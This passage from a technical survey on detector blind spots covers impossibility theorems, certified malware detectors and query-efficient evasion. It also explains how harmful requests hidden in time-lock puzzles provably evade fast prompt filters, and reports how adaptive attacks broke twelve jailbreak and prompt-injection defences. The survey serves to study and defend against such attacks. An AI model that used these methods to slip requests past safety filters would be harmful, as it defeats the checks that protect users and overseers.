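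Pal and colleagues stress that this doesn't contradict the earlier theorem, which is informative only when the data are fairly spread out. Their argument is persuasive for images. The evidence from human vision supports it, and so do image classifiers that have a certified guarantee (a proof that no change within a stated attack set can alter the classifier's output) for a useful share of ordinary test images.

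It is less clear that the reply helps with malware or fraud. It requires the classes to stay separable after the attacker's changes, and a malware author is trying to make harmful files look like harmless ones. The packer that Aghakhani and colleagues wrote left no useful separation between the classes in the features. Whether a robust detector exists therefore depends partly on which features the defender measures. Human performance isn't evidence that one exists either, because people don't recognise malware by looking at its bytes.

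### Detectors that exist but cannot be found

Pal and colleagues proved that robust classifiers can exist without giving a general method for finding them. Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples from Computational Constraints*, had already shown that finding one can be the hard part. They listed four possible reasons why every known classifier was vulnerable:

1. No robust classifier exists.
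2. Finding one takes too many training examples.
3. There are enough examples, but finding one takes too much computation.
4. Nobody has yet hit on the right method.

With the best defence at the time, a classifier labelled fewer than half of the CIFAR-10 photographs correctly when an attacker made very small changes to them, while ordinary classifiers labelled more than 95% of unaltered photographs correctly. All four explanations were consistent with these results.

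Bubeck and colleagues argued against the second. Suppose a list of *F* candidate classifiers includes a robust one. The defender tests every candidate on the training examples, allowing for every change the attacker could make, and keeps the best. The number of examples needed grows only with log *F*, so doubling the list adds a fixed number of examples. If there are 2^*d* candidates for inputs with *d* dimensions, a number of examples proportional to *d* is enough, but checking the candidates one by one takes time exponential in *d*.

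To show that the third explanation can be true, Bubeck and colleagues constructed a classification task. The two classes look like the same random noise in almost every direction. In a few hidden directions they are well separated, but their averages, spreads and many finer statistics still match those of the noise. Anyone who knows the hidden directions can classify the inputs with a wide margin for error. Bubeck and colleagues then added one more number to each input, 0 for one class and a small value ρ for the other. Simple training methods find this number and classify ordinary inputs perfectly, but an attacker who can change an input by ρ can switch the number to the other class's value. The extra number is a pure example of what Ilyas and colleagues call a useful but fragile feature.

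The theorem covers learners that get information about the data only by choosing functions and receiving each function's average over the data, correct to within a small error. Most standard training methods work this way, including the gradient descent used for neural networks. Bubeck and colleagues proved that any such learner needs an exponential number of these averages to find a robust classifier for their task, even if every average is extremely precise. The proof relies on no unproved assumption, but it doesn't cover learners that use individual examples in other ways.

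The result for a second task covers all efficient learners, but it relies on an assumption from cryptography. The task is to distinguish random strings of bits from the outputs of a pseudorandom generator, a program that expands a short random seed into a long string that looks random. There are far fewer seeds than possible strings. If the seed has 100 bits and the output has 200, the outputs make up only one in 2^100 of all possible strings, so a random string is almost certainly far from all of them. A robust classifier therefore exists, but no efficient program can tell the two classes apart.

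Bubeck and colleagues then used a generator with a secret key. Anyone with the key can classify the strings quickly, but an efficient learner cannot learn to do this from examples unless a standard cryptographic assumption is false. In the original construction, an attacker could corrupt the part of the string that the key-holder relied on, so the quick classifier might not be robust. Degwekar and Vaikuntanathan noticed this flaw and showed how to repair it with an error-correcting code.

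Both tasks are artificial, and Bubeck and colleagues say the most important open question is whether the results extend to natural data. If malware detection were like their first task, adversarial training would fail even though a robust detector existed, and collecting more examples wouldn't help. A defender who already knew from another source which properties mattered could still build the detector by hand. Nobody has shown that malware, spam or fraud is like this, so the result shows only that the third explanation is possible.

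### Filters faster than the model they guard

A prompt filter is a detector that checks messages to a chatbot before the language model processes them. It usually has to use less computing power than the model. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that this difference can create a blind spot.

The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to create but takes a long computation to solve. The best-known kind uses a number *n*, the product of two secret primes. The solver starts with another number and squares it repeatedly, *t* times in all, keeping only the remainder after division by *n* each time. As far as anyone knows, extra computers don't help, because each squaring needs the result of the last. The puzzle's creator knows the primes and can use them as a shortcut.

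A toy version uses *n* = 77, which is 7 × 11, with a starting number of 2 and ten squarings. The solver gets 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and finally 16. Ten squarings raise 2 to the power 1,024. The creator multiplies 7 − 1 by 11 − 1 to get 60, finds that 1,024 divided by 60 leaves a remainder of 4, and calculates 2⁴ = 16 straight away. Real puzzles use primes hundreds of digits long, so a solver has no practical way to find them.

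In the proof, the attacker locks a harmful request inside such a puzzle and disguises the puzzle as the random choices used to write an innocent-looking prompt. Ball and colleagues construct a language model that recovers those choices, solves the puzzle and carries out the request. A filter that doesn't run long enough to solve the puzzle cannot distinguish these prompts from innocent ones.

The false-positive rate enters this theorem directly. Let η be the most by which the filter's chance of flagging one of these harmful prompts can exceed its chance of flagging an innocent one. Then

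miss rate ≥ 1 − false-positive rate − η.

Ball and colleagues prove that η becomes very small as the puzzle's security setting increases. A fast filter that flags 1% of innocent prompts will then miss nearly 99% of the disguised ones. An attacker can easily exploit this blind spot, and retraining doesn't remove it, because a single method of writing prompts defeats every filter that is fast enough to fall under the theorem. Cohen's argument, by contrast, requires a new program for each detector.

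In this theorem, a filter is "fast enough" if its running time grows more slowly than *t*^*c*, where *t* is the number of steps needed to solve the puzzle and *c* is a fixed number between 0 and 1. If *c* were one half and the puzzle took a trillion steps, the filter would have to run in well under a million steps. The theorem may not cover a filter that is only ten or a hundred times faster than its model.

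The theorem doesn't cover a filter as powerful as the model, because such a filter can solve the puzzle and read the request. Ball and colleagues give two reasons for setting such filters aside. A company that had one could use it in place of the untrusted model, and it would also have to make sure that the filter itself was safe. These are reasons a company might not want a powerful filter, but they don't prove that one would fail, and a company worried enough about misuse could decide to pay for one.

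The theorem also assumes that the filter has no access to the model's internal activity, so it does not cover detectors like Fomin's, which read that activity. Ball and colleagues conclude that safety requires access to the model's internals, but they do not prove that such access is enough.

Another defence is to check the model's answers. Ball and colleagues accept that this is easy when harm is easy to recognise in an answer, but they prove a separate theorem for cases where it isn't. In those cases, the harm depends on the solution to a puzzle hidden in the answer, and even a filter that runs for longer than the model cannot find that solution. This theorem is much more artificial than the one about prompts, because its proof also constructs the standard of harm. Two further theorems show that an attacker can defeat every filter that runs in a practical amount of time, but they assume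 that the model cooperates with the attacker using a secret or public key. Ball and colleagues also show that if a watermark (a hidden statistical mark in text) survived a given kind of rewriting, an attacker could use it to smuggle requests past a filter that rewrites prompts in that way before passing them on.

The main theorem's weakest point is that it relies on a model built to look for puzzles in its users' choice of words. No company would intentionally build such a chatbot, and Ball and colleagues admit that theirs may be "contrived". They answer that flaws which look contrived have caused real damage before, and cite the theft of more than $60 million from Ethereum smart contracts in 2016 through a weakness that had seemed purely theoretical. A milder version of their result is plausible for ordinary models, because a large model may be able to decode a disguised request that a small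 filter can't. Experiments are needed to measure how often that happens. The theorem proves that no fast filter can protect every possible model, but a defender needs to know only whether a filter can protect the one they use.

### Whether the assumptions still hold

New algorithms cannot overturn Cohen's theorem, the bound of Shafahi and colleagues, the reply to that bound, or Bubeck and colleagues' theorem about learners that use statistics, because none of these assumes that any problem is hard to compute. The two cryptographic results do assume that it is hard to find two large secret primes from their product. Anyone who could find the primes quickly could learn the key in Bubeck and colleagues' second task and solve Ball and colleagues' puzzles without the wait. A large enough quantum computer could do this, so strictly speaking both results apply only to defenders who don't have one.

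Neither of the two proofs uses lattices, so both are unaffected by the new quantum attack on lattice problems that the AI company Anthropic published on 30 November 2026. Lattice problems are a different family of mathematical problems that many newer encryption systems use. Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, concluded that two structured versions, Ring-LWE and Module-LWE, can no longer count as hard for quantum computers, although the attack is still impractical. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, stresses that the attack does not break lattice-based cryptography.

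The attack could matter for a future version of the filter theorem. Cryptographers have built time-lock puzzles from lattice problems, hoping they will withstand quantum computers, and Ball and colleagues left open whether their proof could use these puzzles. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers, notes that Anthropic found no better attack on unstructured lattices, and that Anthropic's other results strengthen the case for relying on these lattices. A version of the theorem based on unstructured lattices would therefore still rest on a well-supported assumption.

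Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, reports that British and American agencies have confirmed a separate weakness in algorithms "currently in use" but have not named the algorithms. Encryption based on products of two primes is widely used, so the weakness could affect the assumptions behind both proofs, or it could be unrelated to them. If it gives a fast way to find the primes, the main theorem on prompt filters would need a different kind of puzzle. The version in which the model and the attacker share a secret key would still hold, because it needs only the much weaker assumption that some functions are easy to compute and hard to reverse.

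## Can a detector be guaranteed to have no blind spots against a stated attack?

A detector can be guaranteed to have no blind spots against an attack if the defender specifies that attack exactly. Some detectors, like some image classifiers, are certified, meaning they have a proof that covers a stated set of attacks. Adversarial training, which most defenders try first, gives no such proof. Certified detectors are the strongest evidence against the claim that every detector has blind spots, but certification reduces accuracy and covers only the attacks the defender specified.

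### Scores that can only rise

A detector is monotonic if raising a feature never lowers its score. The defender can make the linear detector in the earlier worked example monotonic by replacing its negative weights with zero. The malicious program's score then stays at 7 whatever harmless features its author adds, so padding can no longer get the program past the detector.

Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz generalise this in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*. Write *P* ≤ *P*′ if the changes available to the attacker can turn program *P* into program *P*′. Let φ(*P*) be the program's features, *f* the score and τ the threshold. The detector is robust if, whenever *P* ≤ *P*′,

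*f*(φ(*P*)) ≥ τ implies *f*(φ(*P*′)) ≥ τ.

The definition limits the kinds of change an attacker can make, but not the number of changes. This suits malware better than the limits used for images, which allow only small changes.

The theorem requires that the attacker's changes never lower any feature and that the detector be monotonic. Every change then raises the score or leaves it the same, so a flagged program stays flagged.

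Finding suitable features is harder than building a monotonic model. Suppose 100 of a file's 1,000 bytes have a certain value. If the attacker adds 900 other bytes, the count stays at 100 but the share falls from 10% to about 5%. A monotonic detector can therefore use the count but not the share, and common feature sets contain many shares. Gimenez and colleagues hand-picked 40 features that are hard to lower without the program's source code, such as the number of sections and imported functions. An attacker with the source code can remove imports, and the guarantee then no longer applies.

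They also proved a converse, that every robust detector can be rewritten as a monotonic detector that works on hidden features, which are computed from the original ones. The simplest hidden feature is the verdict itself, 1 for flagged and 0 for passed. If the detector is robust, no attacker can lower this feature, and the detector is trivially monotonic in it. (The published proof uses the score instead, which requires a slightly stronger assumption, because a robust detector's score may fall as long as it stays above the threshold.) So defenders can restrict themselves to monotonic designs without ruling out any robust detector in principle. The converse doesn't help them find the hidden features, though, since they would need the robust detector first.

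ERDALT, a neural network by the same researchers, is designed to learn hidden features from examples of attacks. For example, an attacker might replace one Windows function with an equivalent one. This lowers the first function's count and raises the second's, but their sum doesn't change, so the network can safely use it. ERDALT would have a certified guarantee if its training covered every effect that the attacker's changes can have on the features. In practice it is trained on only a sample of attacks, so its robustness has to be tested by experiment.

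The researchers compared designs by running eight automated attacks, each for up to a minute, on 200 malicious files that the detector had caught. "Boosted trees" are the kind of model Anderson and colleagues used.

| Detector | Features | Area under the curve | Files on which every attack failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | Standard | 97.5% | 75.0% |
| Monotonic boosted trees | Standard | 92.7% | 73.5% |
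| ERDALT | Standard | 93.0% | 96.0% |
| Random forest | Hand-picked | 94.6% | 98.5% |
| Boosted trees | Hand-picked | 92.3% | 99.0% |
| Monotonic boosted trees | Hand-picked | 76.2% | 100% |
| Monotonic neural network | Hand-picked | 69.0% | 100% |

Only the detectors in the last two rows have a guarantee. For boosted trees, the guarantee lowered the area under the curve by 16 points, and the guaranteed version improved on the ordinary one by only two files in 200. Gimenez and colleagues preferred the random forest, which has no guarantee. That choice is reasonable against the attacks they tried, but one minute of an automated attack is a weak test of what an adaptive attacker could do. The monotonic trees did badly on the standard features, as expected from the theorem, because the attacker could lower many of those features.

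### Why monotonic detectors lose accuracy

A monotonic detector cannot treat any feature as a sign that an app is harmless. If a harmless app has every feature of a malicious app plus others, the harmless app must score at least as high, so the detector cannot catch the malicious app without also wrongly flagging the harmless one. *More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) found this problem for 32% of Android malware when the detector used a fixed list of 10,000 features. The figure fell to 3% when the detector could use every feature of an app, including ones that first appeared after training.

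Their detector, MalSets, uses this property. An Android app's features are text strings, such as the names of the permissions it requests. MalSets converts each string into a list of 200 numbers. For each position in the list, it keeps the largest number from any of the app's strings, then adds up these 200 maxima using weights that are never negative. Most detectors instead add up the contributions of all the strings. If a suspicious permission contributes 5 and some added harmless code contributes −4, the sum falls to 1, but the maximum stays at 5. Adding strings can therefore never lower the MalSets score, even if the attacker knows everything about the model.

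Herzog and colleagues trained detectors on apps from 2021, updated them every month with 400 newly labelled apps, and tested them over 30 months. The table gives F1, a score out of 100 that combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are real.

| Design | Ordinary version | Monotonic version |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 30.5 | 23.6 |
| Boosted trees | 38.1 | 23.9 |
| Standard neural network | 37.5 | 13.1 |
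| MalSets | 48.1 | 38.4 |

A white-box attack that added up to 100 pieces of code from harmless apps succeeded at least 96% of the time against each ordinary version and never against a monotonic one. Herzog and colleagues then had the attacker alter every malicious app, and let the detectors learn from the altered apps in their monthly updates. The best ordinary detector scored 36.7, or 34.1 when the attacker also tried to keep the altered apps from being picked for labelling. MalSets still scored 38.4. The guarantee therefore lowers the score by nearly ten points when nobody attacks and raises it by about two to four when every malware author does, so whether it is worth having depends on how common padding is.

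A guarantee can also bring more false alarms. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers*, trained monotonic detectors on a small collection of PDF files and got about 99% accuracy with a false-positive rate just under 2%. An ordinary neural network had 99.9% accuracy and a false-positive rate of 0.07%. On 999,000 harmless files a day, the ordinary network would raise about 700 false alarms and a monotonic detector nearly 20,000. The researchers also point out that an earlier monotonic detector caught only 62% of malware in a test on more than 1.1 million programs.

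Attackers can do more than add features. Malware authors can rewrite or disguise the suspicious parts of a program so that the detector no longer finds them, which Herzog and colleagues leave as an open problem. An attacker could also poison the training data by adding malicious features to harmless apps.

### Voting over damaged copies

Randomised smoothing is a way to get a guarantee for almost any classifier, including a large neural network. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, worked out the exact guarantee for images. (This is Jeremy Cohen, not the Fred Cohen of the virus theorem.) The method has four steps:

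1. Make many copies of the input and add random noise to each, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.
2. Run the classifier on every copy.
3. Return the most common answer.
4. Use the size of the majority to calculate a radius within which no change to the input can alter that answer.

With two possible answers, the radius is

*R* = σ · Φ⁻¹(*p*),

where *p* is the share of noisy copies that get the winning answer. Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the point on a standard normal curve with a share *p* of the curve below it. If σ is 0.5 and 90% of the copies agree, then Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and the radius is 0.64. If 99% agree, the radius is 1.16.

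The formula works because moving the input by a distance *d* moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by *d*. If *d* is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds mostly overlap, so the vote can't change much. In the worst case the winning share falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − *d*/σ). In the example, a move of 0.3 could reduce the majority from 90% to 75%, and a move of 0.64 could reduce it to 50%. Cohen and colleagues proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from the vote alone.

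Nobody can test every noisy copy, so *p* has to be estimated. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies of each image, which took 110 seconds per photograph on their larger dataset. The stated radius had at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong.

The noise also makes images harder to recognise. In a test on photographs of 1,000 kinds of object, the classifier tuned for a radius of 0.5 got 67% right when they were unaltered, and 49% both right and certified at that radius. For the classifier tuned for a radius of 3, the figures were 44% and 12%. Even a radius of 1 covers only small changes, such as turning one pixel from black to white or changing 1,000 pixels by about 3% of the brightness range.

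An attacker who stays within the radius cannot change the winning answer but can sometimes make the vote so close that the classifier declines to answer. If the defender lets the input through whenever that happens, the attacker still evades the detector.

### Smoothing for malware

*RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) randomly deletes bytes from a program instead of adding a little noise to them, because a slightly different byte can be a completely different instruction. In the main setting, each copy of a program loses each byte with probability 99.5%, so about one byte in 200 remains. A neural network trained to recognise malware from the remaining bytes classifies each copy, and a vote across the copies decides the result.

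Suppose the detector classifies 90% of the copies as malicious, and an attacker then overwrites *r* bytes of the program. A copy can change only if at least one of the overwritten bytes survives the deletion, so the attacker affects at most 1 − 0.995^*r* of the copies. For *r* = 101 this is 39.7%, which leaves at least 50.3% of the vote for "malicious". For *r* = 102 the vote could fall just below half, so the certified radius is 101 bytes. Huang and colleagues proved that the same radius holds when the attacker also inserts and deletes bytes.

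| Chance of deleting each byte | Accuracy | Median certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| No smoothing | 98.9% | None |
| 99% | 98.1% | 68 bytes |
| 99.5% | 96.5% | 137 bytes |
| 99.9% | 83.7% | 688 bytes |

At a 99.5% deletion rate, even a unanimous vote would certify only 138 bytes, so a better neural network could hardly improve the median of 137. Deleting more bytes would raise it, but accuracy then falls quickly. Huang and colleagues also found that moving the decision threshold could raise the median radius for malicious files to as much as 582 bytes at the same accuracy. The loss of accuracy was greater on a second collection of files, where achieving a radius of 68 bytes reduced accuracy from 98.9% to 86.9%.

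A radius of 137 bytes is only about 0.06% of a typical file in the test, but it can still be useful. Huang and colleagues ran a widely used set of handwritten malware rules and found that 83% of the matches depended on fewer than 128 bytes, so an attacker could evade most of those rules with an edit of that size. But the guarantee doesn't cover a malware author who pads a file with thousands of bytes. When the researchers tried six published attacks with no limit on the number of edits, four usually went well beyond the certified radius. Smoothing still gave the lowest attack success rate for four of the six, but outside the radius that is an experimental result, not a guarantee.

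Other researchers have changed the attack set to match how attackers behave. *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing* (Gibert, Demetrio and colleagues, 2024) presents a detector that classifies continuous sections of a file, because attackers usually add content in particular places. An addition in one place affects only the sections that overlap it, whereas changes scattered through the file could affect every section.

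Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Certified Malware Detection*, smoothed the features instead of the bytes. They sorted 2,381 features into groups of about 50, set a fifth of the groups to zero at random, added noise to some of the remaining features, and took a vote over 50 randomised copies. Their guarantee covers only limited changes to the feature values. It is hard to say how much this restricts an attacker, because one easy change to a file can change many features at once. Fifty votes are also few. Even if all 50 agree, the statistical method they use shows only that at least about 93% of all possible randomised copies would agree, at the usual 95% confidence level.

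### How many examples a robust detector needs

The guarantees so far apply to a particular detector after training. Learning theorists have also asked when training is guaranteed to find a robust detector from a finite number of examples.

Their answer depends on how varied the candidate detectors are, which they measure by the VC (Vapnik-Chervonenkis) dimension, the largest number of inputs that the candidates can label in every possible way. Straight lines on a flat surface can divide three points in all eight ways, as long as the points are not in a row, but they can't divide four points in all sixteen. Their VC dimension is therefore 3, and for linear detectors with *n* features it is *n* + 1. When there is no attacker, a detector can be learned from a finite number of examples exactly when the VC dimension of the candidates is finite.

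Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal (2018), in *PAC-learning in the presence of adversaries*, counted a detector as right about an input only if it stays right after every change in the attack set. They defined an adversarial VC dimension *d* on this basis and proved that the number of examples needed is at most a constant times

(*d* log(*d*/ε) + log(1/δ)) / ε².

Here ε is how much worse the trained detector may be than the best candidate, and δ is the chance that an unlucky sample makes the guarantee fail. For linear detectors, *d* is still *n* + 1 when the attacker can move an input a limited distance in any direction, so the attacker makes the task harder without increasing the number of examples needed. For other kinds of detector, *d* can be much larger or smaller than the ordinary VC dimension.

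The result for linear detectors requires a symmetric attack set, so it does not cover an attacker who can add features but not remove them. The best linear detector may also perform poorly under attack, and training would then produce a similarly poor one.

Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, proved more generally that a finite VC dimension is enough for robust learning against any attack set, but that the training method may have to produce a detector that is not among the candidates. To show why, they constructed a set of candidates with a VC dimension of only 1. For any method that picks one of these candidates, and however many examples the defender collects, there is a task on which one candidate never fails under attack, but the method has at least a one-in-seven chance of picking another that fails on more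 than an eighth of inputs.

A majority vote among detectors solves the problem. Montasser and colleagues train detectors on small groups of examples, giving more weight to the altered inputs that earlier detectors got wrong. They continue until, for every allowed alteration of every training example, at least five-ninths of the detectors are right.

The number of examples this takes can grow exponentially with the VC dimension, though it grows much more slowly for linear detectors. The theorem also sets no limit on computing time. Finding a detector that is right about every alteration of even a small group of examples may be infeasible, and Bubeck and colleagues showed that this difficulty can arise. So when the VC dimension is finite, the number of examples needed is not a fundamental obstacle to robust detection, but the computing power needed might be.

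Both theorems assume that the inputs, before any attacker alters them, come from the same distribution as the training data, so drift weakens their guarantees. They also limit only the average error, which can be low even when the detector has a blind spot.

### A stable verdict can be wrong

A smoothing guarantee applies to the detector's verdict whether or not it is correct. If the detector passes a malicious file and 99% of the damaged copies get the verdict "harmless", every version of the file within the radius is guaranteed to pass too. A classifier that passes everything has an unlimited radius. Cohen and colleagues, and Huang and colleagues, therefore report certified accuracy, which counts an input only if the verdict is both stable and correct. A defender can calculate this for test files with known labels, but not for a new file.

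Attackers can aim for mistakes that persist under small further changes to the input. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) measures the strength of an attack on a smoothed classifier by the certified radius around the altered input within which the classifier keeps giving the wrong answer.

A guarantee can also be too broad. Huang and colleagues give the example of "He likes cat", which becomes "He loves cat" or "He hates cat" when one word changes. A sentiment classifier that gives the same answer for every one-word change must be wrong about at least one of these sentences. The same could happen with software. Suppose a harmless program downloads its updates from a web address, and a criminal replaces that address with one that supplies malware, an edit of perhaps 30 bytes. If the detector correctly passes the original with a certified radius of 100 bytes, it will also pass the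 malicious version.

Monotonic detectors avoid this problem because their guarantee covers only programs that the detector already flags. Padding a flagged program cannot get it past such a detector, which is an exception to the claim that attackers can always disguise a harmful input. But the guarantee does not cover malware that the detector misses even without padding. A malware family is still a blind spot if the detector has never learned its suspicious features.

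## How many tries does an attacker need to find a blind spot?

In published experiments, attackers usually needed a few hundred tries to get past a detector of malicious PDF files, and a few dozen to get past a filter for malicious prompts. Defenders can limit how many tries an attacker gets or how much each one reveals, but most methods for doing this have had little testing.

### Finding the cheapest way past

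Lowd and Meek posed the problem in 2005. An attacker wants to send an input that the detector flags, and knows of one other input that the detector passes. It can submit any other input and learn whether the detector flags it. The size of an alteration is the weighted sum of the changes to the input's features. The attacker wants to find, with few queries, an altered input that passes, where the alteration is at most 1 + ε times the size of the smallest one that would pass. Lowd and Meek solved the problem for linear detectors by working out where the detector's boundary lies.

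Nelson and colleagues showed that the attacker doesn't need to know the boundary. Their method works on any detector whose flagged region is convex, which means that a straight line between two flagged inputs never leaves the region. Linear detectors are the simplest case. The search goes like this:

1. Pick a cost *C* and list the alterations that spend all of it on one feature, moving that feature either up or down. With *D* features there are 2*D* of them.
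2. Submit them. If the detector flags them all, it also flags every other alteration that costs *C* or less, because those lie between the ones on the list. The cheapest evasion must cost more than *C*.
3. If one of them passes, the attacker has an evasion that costs *C* and can look for a cheaper one.
4. Repeat with a new *C* between the highest cost ruled out and the lowest cost that worked.

Suppose a detector has 100 features and the cheapest evasion costs somewhere between 1 and 1,024 units. The attacker first tests a cost of 32, since 32 is 32 times the lower limit and the upper limit is 32 times 32. Whatever the result, the upper limit is now only 32 times the lower one. After the next round it is 5.7 times the lower limit, then 2.4 times, and after seven rounds less than 1.1 times. In general the number of rounds is

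*L* = log₂[log(*C*₂/*C*₁) / log(1 + ε)], rounded up,

where *C*₁ and *C*₂ are the limits at the start. Each round takes at most 200 queries, so 1,400 queries are always enough to get within 10% of the cheapest evasion. Nelson and colleagues also proved that no method can guarantee this with fewer queries than there are features, which is 100 here.

Copying the whole detector can take far more queries than finding one blind spot. For convex regions in general, the number of queries needed to map the boundary grows exponentially with the number of features (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010, *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*). The attacker doesn't need to map the whole boundary, because it needs only one good input that passes, and most of the boundary has no bearing on where that input is. So a defender can't assume that a model is safe just because it is too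 complicated to copy.

Some detectors are harder to search. An anomaly detector may pass everything inside a ball around normal behaviour and flag the rest, so that the passed region is the convex one. The cheapest evasion may then change many features at once, and no short list of alterations can rule out a given cost. The algorithm that Nelson and colleagues give for this case needs a number of queries that grows roughly as *D*⁵. For 100 features that is ten billion, before counting constants. Theorists call both algorithms efficient, because both counts are polynomial in *D*, but no email provider would answer ten billion test messages. (A faster algorithm may exist.)

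The number of tries also depends on how the attacker measures the size of an alteration. Nelson and colleagues proved that if size is straight-line distance and the flagged region is convex, no efficient algorithm can guarantee an evasion within any fixed factor of the smallest one. Alterations of a given size then form a round surface, which has no corners to check. This is a worst-case result, though, and an attacker who will settle for any evasion small enough for their purposes may find one much sooner.

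All these results assume that the attacker knows which features the detector uses and can choose their values freely, and that the detector doesn't change during the search. A real attacker may know nothing about the features.

### Yes-or-no answers are enough

Dang, Huang and Chang (2017), in *Evading Classifiers by Morphing in the Dark*, gave their attacker only two tools. One randomly inserted, deleted or replaced parts of a PDF file, and the other opened the file in a virtual machine to check whether it was still malicious. The detector answered only "accept" or "reject". An attacker in this position could test files by emailing them to its own account and seeing which ones arrived.

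The detector gives every rejected file the same answer, so the attacker can't tell which one is closer to getting through. Dang and colleagues made their own score by repeatedly altering a file at random and counting the steps until it stopped being malicious and the steps until the detector accepted it. One file stayed malicious for about 42 steps on average, but the detector rejected it until about step 60, so random changes tended to break the attack before they fooled the detector. Their program, EvadeHC, tries 20 random paths at a time, continues from the files where the two counts are most favourable, and stops when the detector accepts a file that is still malicious.

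EvadeHC found working evasions of both tested detectors for all 500 malicious PDFs. Against PDFrate, most files took no more than 494 queries, and the hardest took 786. Against Hidost, the search took an average of five minutes per file, with nine computers running the virtual machines. The test used only files that the altering tool could handle, so the 100% success rate may not hold for every malicious PDF.

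Dang and colleagues then made the detectors stricter and allowed at most 2,500 queries per file. PDFrate normally flags a file when at least half of its decision trees vote "malicious". With this threshold lowered to 0.45, EvadeHC still succeeded on every file. Its success rate fell to 68% at 0.40 and 35% at 0.35.

That is a large improvement for a small change. It may not reduce accuracy much either, because PDFrate's designers reported about the same accuracy for thresholds from 0.2 to 0.8. Most ordinary files score close to 0 or 1. But Dang and colleagues didn't measure false positives at the new thresholds, so a defender would need to measure them on its own files before relying on this change.

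### Twelve defences under stronger attack

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known recent test of adaptive attackers. It reports attacks on 12 published defences meant to protect language models from jailbreaks and prompt injections. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get a model to produce something its maker forbids. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in an email or document that the model will read while working for somebody else.

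Most of the defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Their designers had usually tested them on a fixed collection of known attacks, or with general-purpose attack software that nobody had adapted to the defence. Nasr and colleagues used four kinds of attacker instead, choosing for each defence the ones they expected to work best:

- **Gradient attacks** use the model's internal calculations to choose which words to change.
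- **Reinforcement learning** trains a language model to write attacks, rewarding it for the ones that come closest to working. It gets five attempts in each session and 32 sessions per target.
- **Search** asks a language model to rewrite the most promising earlier attempts. A second model marks each result from 1 to 10, and the search can make up to 800 queries.
- **People** took part in an online competition with more than 500 entrants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes.

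The table shows the automated attacks' highest success rates in the main tests. The tests differed between defences, so small differences in these rates mean little.

| Approach | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Extra instructions to the model | Spotlighting 99%, RPO 98%, Prompt Sandwiching 95% |
| Training the model on known attacks | Circuit Breakers 100%, StruQ 100%, MetaSecAlign 96% |
| A separate filter | PromptGuard 94%, Protect AI 90%, Model Armor 90%, PIGuard 71% |
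| A test hidden from the attacker | MELON 95%, Data Sentinel evaded in every case |

MetaSecAlign had reported an attack success rate of 2% on a standard set of fixed attacks. The same kind of attack got past Spotlighting as little as 1% of the time. These low rates were correct, but they apply only to attackers who don't adapt.

On the 29 scenarios that both people and the automated search attack attempted, at least one person succeeded every time, while the search succeeded on 69%. That comparison favours the people, because hundreds of them could try each scenario and the search had one run. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded on 75%, and the other two succeeded less often than the search.

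### What the filters added

The four filters are the learned detectors in this study. Nasr and colleagues tested them on a simulated assistant that reads messages and can act on them, for instance by sending email. The attacker saw both the filter's score and its verdict. The results below are for the assistant built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Filter | Ordinary tasks completed | Fixed attack succeeds | Search attack succeeds | Median tries to first success |
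|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |

Three of the filters stopped at most a tenth of the search attacks, and raised the median number of tries by 8 to 17. PIGuard did better, with 29% of the attacks still failing after 800 tries, but it interfered with so much harmless text that the assistant completed barely half as many ordinary tasks. Protect AI reduced the assistant's usefulness just as much, but stopped only a tenth of the attacks. Nasr and colleagues doubted that a filter would stay as resistant once it was tuned to a practical false-positive rate.

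An attack in this test must both pass the filter and work on the assistant, so its success rate does not equal the filter's miss rate. The choice of assistant made a big difference. With GPT-5 Mini and no filter, the search succeeded on 75% of scenarios and needed a median of 58 tries. Adding the PIGuard filter lowered the success rate to 49%.

The study doesn't show what an attack would cost. Nasr and colleagues say they did not set out to measure how hard each defence is to break. They gave the attacker ample computing power, and nobody blocked an account after the first hundred suspicious messages. The medians leave out every scenario where the search failed, so they make the typical attack look quicker than it was. The number of tries also omits the cost of the language model that wrote them. The results support the conclusion that these filters don't stop a determined attacker who gets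 this much feedback, but they don't show that such an attack is cheap or that an ordinary criminal would succeed.

The choice of defences matters too. Nasr and colleagues left out systems in which the assistant plans its actions before it reads any untrusted text, because most of the attacks would certainly fail against them. Those systems don't rely on a detector to recognise the attack, but they work only for some kinds of task.

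### Attacks that AI systems write

Adapting an attack to a defence used to take an expert's time, but AI systems can now do some of this work. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) collected defences that protect image classifiers against small changes to a picture. The researchers narrowed more than 600,000 papers to 46 whose code they could run, which gave 51 defences, and added 24 that experts had rewritten as teaching exercises. An AI agent received each defence's description and code and had to write a program that produced images to defeat it.

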